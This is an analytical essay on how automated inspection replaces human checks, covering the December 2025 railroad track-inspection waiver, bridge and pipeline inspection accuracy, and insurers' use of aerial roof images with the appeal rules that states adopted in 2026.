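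BNSF, which already had a waiver for two territories, challenged the refusal in court and won. In the second of two opinions in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) held that a waiver only has to be consistent with railroad safety and doesn't have to improve it. The court also agreed with the agency that, because railroads can run geometry systems as often as they like without a waiver, the right comparison is between automated inspection with all the on-site visits and automated inspection with fewer. Evidence that the automated systems find many defects doesn't show how those two options compare.

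### The waiver of December 2025

On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a five-year waiver open to all railroads. The railroads' association had asked to cut visual inspections to two a month, and the agency allowed one a week. On each part of the network it enters, a railroad has to follow this cycle:

1. It runs a geometry system over all main track and sidings at least once a month.
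2. A qualified person reviews the data. Every exception counts as a defect unless the reviewer judges it an error, such as a false gauge reading at a frog.
3. The railroad protects trains from the most serious defects as soon as the reviewer confirms them, and from the rest within 24 hours. Staff measure every defect on the track.
4. By the Saturday after a run, the railroad calculates the number of defects per 100 miles tested.
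5. If the figure is above 2.0, inspectors go back to two visits a week from the next inspection week, until it returns to 2.0 or below.

A second limit, of 0.1 per 100 miles, applies to the most serious defects. Each class of track has its own speed limit, and faster classes have stricter geometry limits. A defect falls in this group if the track would have to drop at least two classes to meet the geometry limits.

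The association had proposed letting railroads exceed the limits for two months in a row before restoring visits. The agency rejected this because it did too little to counter the risk of derailment.

### How worsening track can pass

The figure that decides whether visits return comes from the same instrument that replaced them. Leaving false alarms aside, it is

measured rate = true rate × share of defects detected.

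Suppose the track really has 3.0 geometry defects per 100 miles, which is well above the limit.

| Share detected | Measured rate when the true rate is 3.0 | Highest true rate that passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 5.0 |

If its instrument finds 60% of defects, the railroad reports 1.8 and keeps the reduced schedule, so using a less sensitive instrument makes it easier to pass.

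This matters less if sensitivity stays constant, because a doubling of defects would still double the measured rate. The agency also took its limits from BNSF's earlier waiver, so they already reflect what a working system tends to report. The dangerous case is when the track and the instrument deteriorate together. If the true rate rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the share detected falls from 90% to 60%, the measured rate stays at 1.8.

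The rate also depends on how often the railroad tests. If 1,000 miles of track develop 25 new defects a month, and the railroad finds and repairs all of them at the next run, one run a month gives 2.5 defects per 100 miles tested, which is high enough to bring the visits back. Two runs a month find the same 25 defects over 2,000 miles tested, which gives 1.25. The improvement is partly real, because each defect stays in the track for about half as long, but the track is deteriorating just as fast.

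Figures that BNSF Railway (2021) gave North Dakota legislators show both effects. As the company increased its testing there from 9,380 miles to 23,212, the defect rate fell from 12.33 to 2.32 per 100 miles, a drop of 81%. Multiplying the rates by the miles gives about 1,160 defects before the increase and 540 after, a drop of 53%.

Averaging can also hide a line with many defects, because railroads choose how to group their lines when calculating the rate. If a 300-mile line had 20 defects per 100 miles and the rest of its 12,000-mile group had one per 100 miles, the group's rate would be only about 1.5. In a group of 220 miles, by contrast, one serious defect in a monthly run gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit for serious defects.

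More fundamentally, the calculation includes only track geometry. Inspectors also used the visits to check ties, joints, drainage and switches, but if these get worse, the measured rate won't change until the rails move.

### Safeguards outside the count

The remaining weekly visit is the most important safeguard, because the inspector can see problems the instrument can't detect. Railroads must report the defects inspectors find, but these don't affect the two rates, so an inspector could find dozens of rotten ties on a line without triggering the return of the second visit.

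The agency may also run its own geometry vehicles over the same track and could use the results to correct the rate. Suppose a federal vehicle follows a railroad's system before any repairs and finds 100 defects, of which the railroad's system had reported 60. If the railroad's system catches 60% of defects, a measured rate of 1.8 implies a true rate of about 3.0. Sampling error in the 60% gives a 95% range of roughly 2.6 to 3.6, all of it above the limit. The true rate could be higher still, because the two systems may miss some of the same defects.

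The agency surveys more than 150,000 miles of track a year, so such comparisons are practical. The waiver letter permits them but doesn't require any particular number. The Department of Transportation OIG (2022), the department's internal watchdog, found that the agency couldn't ensure it was using its oversight resources where they were most needed until it improved its goals and reporting for these vehicles. The agency agreed to all six recommendations.

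Known defects would provide another check. The 2017 study describes a 500-foot test track in Colorado, built with federal funding, where staff can use shims to move the rails by known amounts. Running each railroad's system over it periodically would reveal a loss of sensitivity, although only for the kinds of deviation staff had created.

Railroads must also report any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however small the damage. These reports are the least ambiguous evidence of a missed hazard, but they arrive after the harm and are too rare to guide weekly decisions.

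The ban on manipulating data covers temporarily lowering the speed limit on a whole line just before a geometry run to avoid recording defects. The lower speed would put the line in a class with looser limits on track geometry, so the same crooked rails would be legal. The railroad could then restore the old speed after the run without repairing anything. The agency encourages railroads to slow trains over track they know to be bad, but forbids them from lifting the restriction until they have fixed the track.

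Reviewers can also lower the rate by mistakenly dismissing real defects as errors. Staff must check every confirmed defect on the track, but the letter doesn't require them to visit the places that reviewers dismissed. Like biopsies performed only on flagged lesions, these checks reveal false alarms but not missed defects. Visiting a random sample of the dismissed exceptions would cost little.

The agency can also pause the waiver for a railroad that meets every limit, for instance after derailments caused by the track or if federal inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's own. It can change or withdraw the waiver if it receives new safety information. Visits resume automatically if the railroad exceeds either of the two limits, but the agency must decide whether to restore them because of something the instrument can't measure.

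### The dispute over who finds more

The most striking figures in the railroads' favor are the 4.54 defects per 100 miles found with automated inspection and the 0.01 found with manual inspection. In the court's first opinion in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) attributed both figures to "observation by BNSF". The Associated Press report gives the same figures but attributes the 4.54 to the technology combined with reduced visits. Neither account specifies which kinds of defects BNSF counted, although the company's main claim was about geometry.

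The way BNSF counted miles could also explain part of the gap. Suppose inspectors cover 100 miles of track eight times in a month and find one defect, while a geometry car covers the same track once and also finds one. The car's rate is 1.0 defect per 100 miles inspected and the inspectors' rate is 0.125, although both found the same number of defects on the same track.

Even if the rate of 4.54 is accurate, its meaning is ambiguous. The railroads cite it as evidence that the instrument is sensitive, but under the 2025 waiver, a rate that high would count as evidence of bad track and bring back the second weekly visit.

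Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that BNSF's geometry defect rate on its main Chicago to Los Angeles route fell by 63% in a year. In Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests as CSX Prepares July 2026*, an association spokesperson says automated inspection has cut geometry defects by 90% in some cases. Frequent measurement followed by prompt repair probably does improve geometry. But if both figures are based on defects per mile tested, as the first appears to be, more frequent testing would also have lowered the rates. Neither figure separates the effect of extra runs from that of fewer visits.

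The track workers' claim that automation can detect only 26% of track defects has a different weakness. Their union, BMWED, describes the other 74% as a share of the defects "identified by human track inspectors", which leaves out any defects they missed. If inspectors find 100 defects, 26 of them detectable by machine, and the machine finds another 200 that they missed, the machine can detect 226 of the 300 known defects, or 75%.

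The records that two railroads filed before starting under the waiver allow a better comparison. BMWED's summary gives these counts:

| Railroad | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by automated systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The automated systems found 4.6 times as many geometry defects as inspectors on BNSF and about twice as many on Union Pacific. Both ratios are far below the 200 to 1 that the railroads have also cited. On BNSF, inspectors found at least 42 of the most serious geometry defects and the automated systems found 10, so inspectors were not redundant even on geometry. However, inspectors covered the track far more often, which gave them more chances to find defects.

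About 98% of the defects the inspectors found were unrelated to geometry. These counts don't show how dangerous each defect was, and a loose fastener is not equivalent to rails that have spread apart. Still, the counts are good evidence that the two methods mostly find different defects.

The union's allies in Congress want to end the experiment. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) proposed requiring two visits a week on most main lines and banning waivers for any inspection method that fails to detect every recognized type of defect. No available technology could meet that standard, and inspectors who miss more than half of the problems on a line fall far short of it in practice. A fairer test would be whether the whole system lets dangerous defects persist more often with one visit a week than with two.

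### The first months under the waiver

By August 2026, four of the largest railroads had entered the program.

| Railroad | Start in 2026 | Track miles | Visual inspections |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Union Pacific | March 29 | 2,198 | Cut to one a week, according to BMWED |
| BNSF | April 5 (south), July 5 (north) | 23,933 | Cut to one a week in the south, according to BMWED |
| CSX | July 1 | More than 4,500 | Reduction permitted |
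| Norfolk Southern | August 2 | Not stated | Not reduced around Altoona |

CSX's territory includes parts of the busy East Coast corridor. Leffler reports that CSX planned to use nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-based system.

The Norfolk Southern line near Altoona, Pennsylvania, had four derailments in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect, on August 11 and October 23. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced its visits there. If that is true, the derailments are not evidence about the effect of reducing visits.

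Union Pacific's record is more relevant because the company did reduce on-site inspections. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports three derailments on the company's waiver territory in just over a month. The union doesn't say what caused the derailments or how many are usual on those lines, so they are a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of harm. Union Pacific had divided its 2,198 miles into ten groups, and three exceeded the limit for serious defects. A typical group was so small that one serious defect would put it over the limit. BNSF divided its 23,933 miles into two groups, and a group of that size can have about a dozen serious defects in a monthly run and still pass.

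The same letter reports that in the first month inspectors found about 3,573 defects and the automated systems 454. These totals have the opposite problem from BNSF's rates, because they favor inspectors for covering the track more often. The union also objects that inspectors found defects after a geometry system had already run over the track. The system may have missed some of these, but others may have developed since the run or been of a kind it doesn't measure. The union's more worrying claim is that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100. If a railroad cuts inspectors' visits to untested track, it reduces human inspection without providing automated inspection.

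The number of defects that inspectors find can't settle the matter either, because with half as many visits they may find fewer defects even while the track gets worse. A better measure is the number of defects that an outside inspector finds on surprise visits to lines on each schedule. If these audits found 20 serious defects on 1,000 miles inspected twice a week and 30 on 1,000 miles inspected once a week, the difference could easily be chance. A difference between 100 and 150 defects on 5,000 miles each would be hard to explain by chance.

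The agency plans to consider further cuts after the first year of results. Although it granted the waiver a year ago, Union Pacific, the first to start, won't complete a full year on the reduced schedule until late March 2027.

### Bridges and the limits of human inspection

Bridge inspections give regulators even more reason to doubt that inspectors find what they should on a visit. In 2001, the Federal Highway Administration published a study in which 49 inspectors from 25 states examined the same test bridges. They rated the condition of each main part from 0 to 9, and only about two-thirds of the ratings fell within one point of the average. When inspectors examined welds closely for cracks, they correctly identified crack indications only about 4% of the time.

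In later trials at Purdue University, inspectors searched steel specimens with known fatigue cracks, the method used to measure probability of detection in aircraft parts. They had roughly a 50% chance of finding a crack an inch long, and the chance reached 90% only for cracks several inches long.

Drones could photograph the same welds without ropes, lifts or lane closures. But federal bridge standards, revised in 2022, require a hands-on inspection, defined as within arm's length, of steel members whose failure could bring down the bridge. A drone can help plan such an inspection or record what the inspector finds, but can't replace it. One good reason for the rule is that an inspector can scrape off rust or tap a bolt. But the crack trials suggest that being close enough to touch a weld doesn't guarantee finding the crack in it. A regulator deciding whether to relax the rule should test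 drones and inspectors on the same known cracks instead of assuming the inspectors would find them all.

The bridge standards also base inspection frequency on condition. The usual limit is 24 months between routine inspections, but it falls to 12 months if a main part is rated 3 or lower, and states can extend it to 48 months for some bridges in good condition. This has the same weakness as the railroad limit, except that the error comes from an inspector instead of an instrument. If a lenient inspector gives a 5 to a bridge that should be rated 3, the bridge stays on the 24-month schedule and the mistake may go uncorrected for two years.

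### Digging up pipelines

Operators inspect buried pipelines from the inside by sending instruments through them with the flow. These in-line tools use magnetic fields or ultrasound to estimate how much of the pipe wall has corroded away. Operators then dig at selected places, clean the pipe and measure it directly.

These digs locate repairs and also test the tool's accuracy. A magnetic tool is typically specified to estimate corrosion depth to within 10% of the wall's thickness, 80% of the time. In 20 digs, the operator should find about 16 estimates within that margin. If 12 or fewer are within it, the operator has good reason to doubt the specification, because a tool that met it would do so badly only about 3% of the time.

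Operators usually dig where the tool reports the deepest corrosion, which is sensible for safety but distorts the test of the tool's accuracy. Some readings are among the deepest because the tool overestimated them, so these digs will tend to show more overestimation than is typical across all readings. An operator who then adjusts every reading downward could underestimate corrosion elsewhere. Adding a few digs at randomly chosen moderate readings would reduce this error.

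Digging only where the tool reports a problem can't show how many problems it missed, and neither can checking only flagged track. But each dig exposes more pipe than the reported spot, so a crew that measures the whole exposed length may find corrosion that the tool never reported. Railroads could do the same by having whoever verifies a defect also inspect the next few hundred yards of track. These neighboring stretches aren't a random sample, because defects tend to cluster, so some digs and track checks still have to be at places where the instrument found nothing.

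### What a reversible reduction needs

Before cutting visits, the operator should list the problems inspectors have been finding and identify another way to find each one in time. Better track geometry measurements can compensate for losing the on-site check of gauge, but not of drainage. If drainage will be checked only on the remaining visits, the operator needs to estimate how much longer a blocked culvert will go unnoticed.

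The decision to restore visits must also rest partly on evidence from outside the instrument. For railroads, this could mean dividing the measured defect rate by a recent, independent estimate of the share of defects the instrument detects, and counting serious defects of any kind that inspectors find. A missed run should restore visits automatically, because otherwise an untested line would look as good as one without defects.

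Some lines, ideally chosen at random from those that qualify for the new schedule, should keep the old one. Comparing a line only with its own past can't separate the effect of fewer visits from that of weather, traffic or a large maintenance budget. BNSF's southern lines changed schedule three months before its northern ones, which allows a rough comparison, but the regions differ in too many ways for it to be conclusive.

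The results also have to cover areas small enough that averaging doesn't hide one bad line. Rates for small areas are erratic, so the operator can judge them over several months while still responding at once to each serious defect.

The operator must keep enough inspectors to return to the full inspection schedule. Under the waiver, a railroad that exceeds a limit on Saturday must make a second visit in the week that begins on Sunday. A company that has cut its inspection staff by half can't comply, even if its procedures require the visit, and the remaining inspectors may have lost some familiarity with the line. Regulators could ask the railroad to hold occasional drills, restoring the full schedule for a week at short notice.

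Each cut in on-site inspections should wait for evidence from lines where the previous cut was made. The Federal Railroad Administration has adopted part of this rule. A railroad that keeps making all its visits can't use its data to argue that fewer would be safe. The agency should also decide in advance what result would justify moving from one visit a week to two a month, and what result would mean returning to two a week everywhere.

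## Learning from appeals and later claims

A home insurer may go years without sending anyone to inspect a roof it already covers, whereas railroads still send someone along the track every week. Verisk's *Capturing the Flavors of Roof Risk with Reliable Data* says that renewals make up 90% of the business and that insurers inspect only 10% of properties. Insurers therefore learn about many of their mistakes from owners who object to a decision or later file a claim. Neither group's roofs are a representative sample of those the insurer has judged.

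### From photograph to nonrenewal

According to a letter to Maryland's regulator from APCIA (2025), a trade association of property insurers, the images come from drones that photograph individual buildings, small planes that fly a grid pattern at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 feet, and satellites. Vendors usually photograph cities again within six months, but can take 18 months or longer to return to rural areas.

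Software then turns the image into numbers. *Quantifying roof damage after wind hazards* (2026) describes a research system that assigns every pixel of a roof to a condition category and divides the damaged area by the total roof area. If 2,000 of a roof's 40,000 pixels show damage, the ratio is 5%. The researchers trained the system on images taken after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, so it looks for storm damage, not ordinary wear. It also marks the parts of a roof that it can't evaluate. An insurer that received only a score from 1 to 5 wouldn't have that information, because a roof half hidden by trees could get the same score as one in full view.

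According to Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026), roof scores can influence a customer's pricing tier, whether the insurer sends an inspector, and how it sorts claims. At renewal, the insurer checks the roof against its underwriting guidelines, the internal rules on which properties it will cover. These may exclude roofs that are above a certain age or have a lot of moss or overhanging trees, as the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *The Truth about Your Roof* (2024) explains. If the roof doesn't meet the guidelines, the insurer sends the owner a nonrenewal notice, which in Massachusetts must arrive at least 45 days before the policy ends.

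It is hard to tell from outside how much people take part in this process. Hilton (2023), in *NAIC*, reported a 2023 survey of 194 home insurers in which 47% said they used AI for underwriting and marketing and 54% for claims. Liberty Mutual, one of the largest US home insurers, says that it doesn't automate underwriting decisions and that a person reviews each case. A company could truthfully say both things even if its software chose which roofs the person looked at. The reviewer could then reverse a false alarm but would never see a damaged roof that the software had cleared. A reviewer who has only the photograph also can't tell that the owner replaced the roof last month.

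### Errors that owners and regulators have reported

For *Roof wars*, San Francisco Standard reporters spoke with more than 25 homeowners who had received nonrenewal notices. The article appears to date from the winter of 2024–25, because it describes a man who bought his house in late 2008 and received his notice "this fall", after 16 years with Liberty Mutual. The copy on the website of United Policyholders, a consumer group, is dated August 2026.

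One owner in Santa Cruz received a photograph of a neighbor's roof. Another, whose roof was less than two years old, heard that the insurer had drone images of damage but then received pictures that looked like satellite images. A third had four contractors inspect a roof that Liberty Mutual had rated poor, and all four said it was in good condition. Several notices blamed algae, mold or moss. When a broker advised one owner to send photographs of the repairs, she asked how she could prove she had removed mold that was never there.

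Regulators describe the same kinds of error. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department found that images in complaints often showed only discoloration, streaking or other cosmetic marks. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) warns about images that are vague, outdated or of the wrong building.

Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The newspaper interviewed a few dozen people, while insurers in California had declined to renew at least 2.8 million policies over the preceding few years, for various reasons. A roofing contractor whose company gets about one call a day from owners with nonrenewal notices told the newspaper that, more often than not, he finds their roofs in fine shape. His account is somewhat credible because he also sells repairs and would profit from finding damage. But owners who believe their roofs are sound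 are the most likely to pay him at least $685 for a report, so sound roofs are probably more common among his customers than among everyone who gets a notice.

To find the rate, someone would have to compare roof scores with physical inspections of the same roofs. Such independent comparisons are hard to find. The IBHS study of the 2020 windstorm in Cedar Rapids compared what people could see in aerial images with insurance claims, so it didn't test a roof score.

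Vendors usually compare their scores with claims too. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Get the Roof Right* reports that properties with the highest risk scores had 30 times the claim rate of those with the lowest. Carrier Management's *How Data Driven Roof Insights Are Helping Carriers Better Manage Property Risk* gives a more modest result from Verisk, which rated the roofs of 38% of US homes moderate to poor and found that loss costs for these homes were about 60% higher than for homes with good roofs.

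These figures are evidence that the scores are useful for setting prices, but they can't tell an owner whether the verdict on a particular roof is right. Suppose a damaged roof costs an insurer three times as much in claims as a sound one, and every roof that scores well is sound. If only 30% of the low-scoring roofs are really damaged, the low-scoring group will cost

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

times as much as the high-scoring group. That is a 60% difference, even though 70% of the low-scoring roofs are sound. The same difference would appear if every low-scoring roof were damaged and damaged roofs cost 60% more, so loss costs alone can't distinguish a precise score from a poor one.

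### Owners who leave no evidence

An owner who gets a wrong notice can appeal, but many can more easily switch insurers. The man who had been with Liberty Mutual for 16 years found another insurer at the same price and never disputed the decision, though he thought the company might have reversed it if he had. Liberty Mutual's records would show only that it sent a notice and the customer left, just as they would if the roof had been falling apart.

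The new insurer may have better information about the roof, but it has no reason to share it with the old one. Its opinion also may not be independent. A lawyer who is suing Liberty Mutual on behalf of another homeowner told the newspaper that other insurers learn about such adverse decisions. If they give weight to an earlier nonrenewal, one wrong decision can lead to several more, and their agreement will look like confirmation of the first.

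Other owners comply. One woman replaced her whole roof for fear of losing her insurance, although a contractor had told her it would last another five years. The man with the nearly new roof paid $4,000 to resurface it. After such work, the next aerial image shows a fresh surface and the score improves. The insurer's file then contains a warning, a repair and a better score, whether or not the warning was correct, and nobody can inspect the old shingles because they have gone to a landfill.

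Insurers could preserve some of this evidence cheaply by asking the roofer for dated close-up photographs before work starts, along with a short description of what the crew found. The laws in Indiana and Georgia require insurers to accept proof that an owner has completed the work, but don't require them to collect evidence that the roof needed it. A roofer selling a new roof has an interest in finding damage, so the photographs matter more than the description.

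### What overturned appeals can prove

Suppose an insurer scores 100,000 roofs and sends nonrenewal notices to the owners of 5,000. Of these 5,000 roofs, 3,500 are damaged and 1,500 are sound.

| What the owner does | Sound roofs | Damaged roofs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moves to another insurer | 700 | 1,600 | 2,300 |
| Repairs or replaces the roof | 400 | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Appeals and wins | 250 | 0 | 250 |
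| Appeals and loses | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Total | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |

The insurer sees only the last column. It reversed 250 decisions, or 5% of the notices, and may report this as its error rate. A consumer group might point out that owners won 250 of 600 appeals, or 42%. In fact, 30% of the notices were false alarms, so the insurer's figure is far too low and the consumer group's is too high.

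The 250 reversals prove that there were at least 250 false alarms. There could have been many more, because 4,400 owners never appealed. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the roof was damaged, since the owner may have been unable to produce evidence that the insurer would accept. In the San Diego case that led to the lawsuit, the owner sent proof of the roof's quality and Liberty Mutual still declined to reinstate the policy.

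Even the lower bound depends on how the insurer records reversals. If it reinstates an owner who has repaired a damaged roof, or a good customer as a favor, and counts that as a successful appeal, some reversals will not be false alarms. It should therefore record the reason for each reversal: the wrong house, an outdated image, a misread surface, a completed repair or a business decision. These categories would also help the insurer decide what to fix. If many reversals involved the wrong house, for example, it should improve its address matching rather than its roof model.

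Changes in the number of reversals are also hard to interpret. If the insurer makes appealing so cumbersome that half as many owners do it, reversals may fall from 250 to about 125 without any improvement in the scores. Reversals may rise in states that require insurers to tell owners about the images, because more owners appeal. A regulator in Georgia who sees more successful appeals in 2027 than in 2026 can't conclude from this alone that the models have got worse.

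The insurer could estimate how many of its notices would be false alarms by inspecting a random sample of the flagged roofs. If an inspector visited 200 of the 5,000, about 60 would be sound, which would put false alarms at 30% of notices, give or take about 6 percentage points. The inspector has to visit before the notices go out, because otherwise some owners will already have replaced their roofs.

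Like other checkers, whoever hears an appeal should look at the owner's evidence before seeing the score.

### Roofs that scored well

Owners whose damaged roofs score well don't appeal, so the insurer is unlikely to learn of the damage until an owner files a claim. Most damaged roofs don't lead to a claim in any one year.

Suppose 2,000 of the 95,000 roofs that the insurer cleared are badly worn. In one year, 6% of the worn roofs and 2% of the sound ones lead to a claim.

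| Cleared roofs | Number | Roof claims in a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Badly worn | 2,000 | 120 |
| Sound | 93,000 | 1,860 |
| Total | 95,000 | 1,980 |

Only 120 of the 1,980 claims, about 6%, come from roofs that the model should have flagged. A severe hailstorm can wreck a sound roof, so a claim by itself is not evidence that the model missed a worn one. Of the 2,000 worn roofs, 1,880 produce no claim.

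The claims adjuster can supply the missing information. While on the roof to assess storm damage, the adjuster could also record the condition of the parts the storm left intact, without having seen the roof's score. The insurer would compare these notes with the last score before the storm. This costs little because the adjuster is already there. But storms don't strike at random, and owners with small losses may not claim, so the results would be a more reliable guide to which kinds of wear the model misses than to how often it misses them.

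An insurer that drops every roof with a low score will never receive claims from those roofs, so it can't learn that most of them would have been fine. If it trains its next model only on the customers it kept, the new scores will reflect the same gap. A database shared among insurers could help by following dropped properties to their next company, much as a cancer registry could follow discharged patients. It would need many properties and several years of data, because even a badly worn roof usually gets through a given year without a claim.

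### What the new rules require

State rules now give owners more ways to challenge an image. They differ in whether anyone has to look at the roof again.

| Measure | Oldest image allowed | How the owner gets the image | Who supplies a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania notice | No fixed limit stated | Not specified | The insurer, by inspecting the roof |
| Tennessee bulletin | No fixed limit | With some claim decisions, or after a complaint | The insurer, if the image is unclear |
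| Indiana law | 24 months | On request | The owner |
| Georgia law | 12 months | With the notice | The owner |
| Legislators' draft model act | 24 months | On request | The owner |

Pennsylvania's notice, which appears to date from May 2024, goes furthest. The department told insurers that they must physically inspect a roof to confirm the type and extent of any damage that an aerial image seems to show, so the insurer has to arrange a new observation. It also said that an insurer can't drop a policy on mere suspicion that the risk has changed.

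Tennessee first issued its bulletin on April 8, 2026, after complaints from homeowners, according to Insurance Journal's *Another State, Tennessee, Warns Insurers About the Proper Use of Drone Images* (2026). A version dated April 14 tells insurers to get clear information when an image is uncertain, "through a physical inspection or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" could allow another photograph. The bulletin is stricter about claims. An insurer commits an unfair practice if it denies a claim solely because of an unclear image, or does not give the owner copies of the images it used to deny the claim or make an offer.

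Indiana's rules took effect on July 1, 2026. Under the text from the Indiana General Assembly, the insurer must tell the owner how to request the images, provide an appeal process, and allow at least 60 days to fix the problem. But these duties apply only when aerial images are the "sole reason" for nonrenewal. An insurer that also considers the roof's age or an earlier claim could argue that the duties don't apply.

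Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1344* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers decisions to drop an owner's insurance policy when images are "a basis" for the decision. The notice must include date-stamped images or instructions for getting them, the steps an owner can take to reverse the decision, and the standards that repairs must meet. Owners get an appeal process and at least 60 days to fix the problem, even if the state's usual notice period is shorter.

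Georgia's law still has some gaps. Its main duties refer to images "produced by an unmanned aerial system or satellite", although its definitions also include pictures from ordinary aircraft. Read strictly, the duties might not cover photographs from piloted planes, one of the industry's main sources. The insurance commissioner must write rules to enforce the law and could try to settle the point in them. The law also excludes reductions in coverage, so an owner whose policy is renewed on worse terms because of a bad image may have no appeal.

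Both state laws let the insurer check an owner's repairs, but neither requires it to check the original damage. Owners who want a new observation have to provide it themselves. In the Bay Area this meant paying at least $685 for the contractor's report, or $200 for one photographer's introductory drone flight. After one couple sent in the drone photographs, their broker replied within an hour that the policy was back in force. Owners who can't afford an inspection are less likely to win an appeal or even to file one, so a neighborhood with few successful appeals may have as many false alarms as one with many successful appeals.

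Showing owners the old image is still useful. They know what their house looks like and when they last replaced the roof, so they can recognize a photograph of the wrong house or of shingles that are no longer there. But they can't tell from the image whether a dark streak is a harmless stain or worn-out asphalt, so someone has to examine the roof to find out.

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) has been trying to write a model act that states could adapt. An earlier version would have required insurers to send images, or a link to them, with every nonrenewal notice, but the committee rejected it 16 to 13 in September 2025 (NCOIL, *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting*, 2025). The new draft, NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), follows Indiana's law, including the words "sole reason". The committee discussed it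 again in July 2026 without adopting it (NCOIL, 2026), and in August NCOIL still listed it as pending for the annual meeting (NCOIL, 2026). The committee's session there was scheduled for November 22 (NCOIL, *2026 Annual National Meeting*, 2026).

A proposed New York bill is closer to Pennsylvania's approach. According to the tracking service BillTrack50, it would bar images more than 180 days old and require an appeal process that could include an in-person inspection. Colorado is considering looser rules. Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Draft of Revised Bulletin No. B-5.57* (2026) objects to a proposal that would raise the state's age limit for images from 12 to 18 months, drop pricing from the guidance, and let insurers act on "signs" of degradation instead of requiring "evidence". Dropping pricing would matter because an owner charged more for a bad roof score may never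 learn the reason, and so has even less chance to report an error than one who receives a nonrenewal notice.

### The industry's arguments

APCIA, an insurers' association, says that stains aren't always cosmetic, because severe streaking can indicate that a shingle has lost the mineral granules protecting its asphalt, which leads to failure. If so, a rule against acting on discoloration could force insurers to keep covering some roofs that are close to leaking. That risk is a good reason to inspect a streaked roof, but it doesn't justify dropping coverage without an inspection, since APCIA says only that streaking indicates a problem "in some cases".

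APCIA also says that requiring a physical inspection after every dispute would eliminate any cost savings from aerial imagery. That may be true for the disputed policy, but not for the insurer's whole business. At the Bay Area contractor's price of $685, visiting all 100,000 roofs in the example would cost $68.5 million. Visiting the 5,000 flagged roofs would cost about $3.4 million, or $34 for each of the 100,000 policies, and visiting only the 600 whose owners appealed would cost about $4 per policy. An insurer buying inspections in bulk would probably pay less per visit. Inspecting only after appeals would miss the false alarms that owners didn't appeal, but adding the random sample of 200 roofs would cost another $1.37 per policy.

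"Physical inspection" can also mean several things. APCIA wants a drone flight to count as one, because a pilot normally operates the drone from the property. A new drone image corrects an outdated photograph and can show whether a dark patch was only a shadow, but it can't reveal loose shingles that still lie flat. A person standing in the yard may see even less than the drone. Verisk argues in Carrier Management's *Verisk Roof Claims Topped 30B in 2024* that ground-level inspections often miss pooled water and missing material. Rules that call for physical confirmation would work better if they specified what the inspector has to examine and from where.

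Insurers and consumer groups disagree about why few owners ask for their images. Paul Martin of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told the legislators in 2025 that there was little demand, and suspected that most owners already knew their roof was in bad shape. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, replied that a notice might not mention that an image existed. Both explanations predict few requests, so the number of requests can't show which is right. An insurer could test this by including the image in a randomly chosen half of its notices. If owners in that half won many more appeals, Bissett's explanation would gain support.

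Sending owners the photographs late can have the same effect as not sending them. Massachusetts Representative David LeBoeuf told NCOIL's *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026) about owners with 30 days' notice who might not receive the photographs until day 25. That leaves five days to find an inspector, fix the problem or appeal. Insurers have objected that sending every owner an image would be expensive, but when legislators asked in 2025 how much it would cost, the industry's representatives couldn't give a figure.

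The dispute over "sole reason" is harder to resolve. Insurers worry that a broader rule would make them keep policies they have other reasons to drop. Suppose an insurer sees a trampoline in an image and, while following up, learns that the owner runs a daycare center in the house. Martin said the 2025 draft might let the owner keep the policy by removing the trampoline, despite the daycare center. But insurers almost always consider several factors, so Bissett called the "sole reason" wording a "poison pill" that would leave the act with nothing to regulate. He suggested covering any nonrenewal that would not have happened without the image. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the insurer can still act on a separate hazard that it would have refused to cover anyway.

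Louisiana Representative Gabe Firment objected that the 2025 draft would regulate an insurer more strictly for using both an image and a visit than for using a visit alone. An inspector can also be wrong, and owners usually have no right to see the inspector's photographs. Legislators could remove this inconsistency by giving owners the same right to see and dispute the evidence, no matter who collected it.

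Michigan Senator Lana Theis said that planes seldom photograph the northern part of her state, so a short limit on image age would force insurers there to pay for special flights. But older images produce more errors. If owners replace their roofs every 20 years on average, about 5% of roofs change each year, so about 5% of 12-month-old photographs and 10% of 24-month-old photographs would show a roof that no longer exists. The share would probably be higher among roofs that looked worn in the photograph, because owners tend to replace those.

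The imagery company Nearmap wants stricter limits on aerial images than most insurers do. Nearmap's *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026) recommends that images be no more than nine months old and that each pixel cover a square of ground no more than 7.5 centimeters wide. On a common type of asphalt shingle, the visible part of each tab is about 30 by 13 centimeters. A missing tab would cover about seven pixels at Nearmap's proposed limit but fewer than two at 15 centimeters, so the recommendation makes technical sense. It would also favor companies that can afford frequent, detailed flights, including Nearmap. The company lists Georgia among states that have adopted or are considering limits of nine months or less, but the law Georgia passed allows 12 months.

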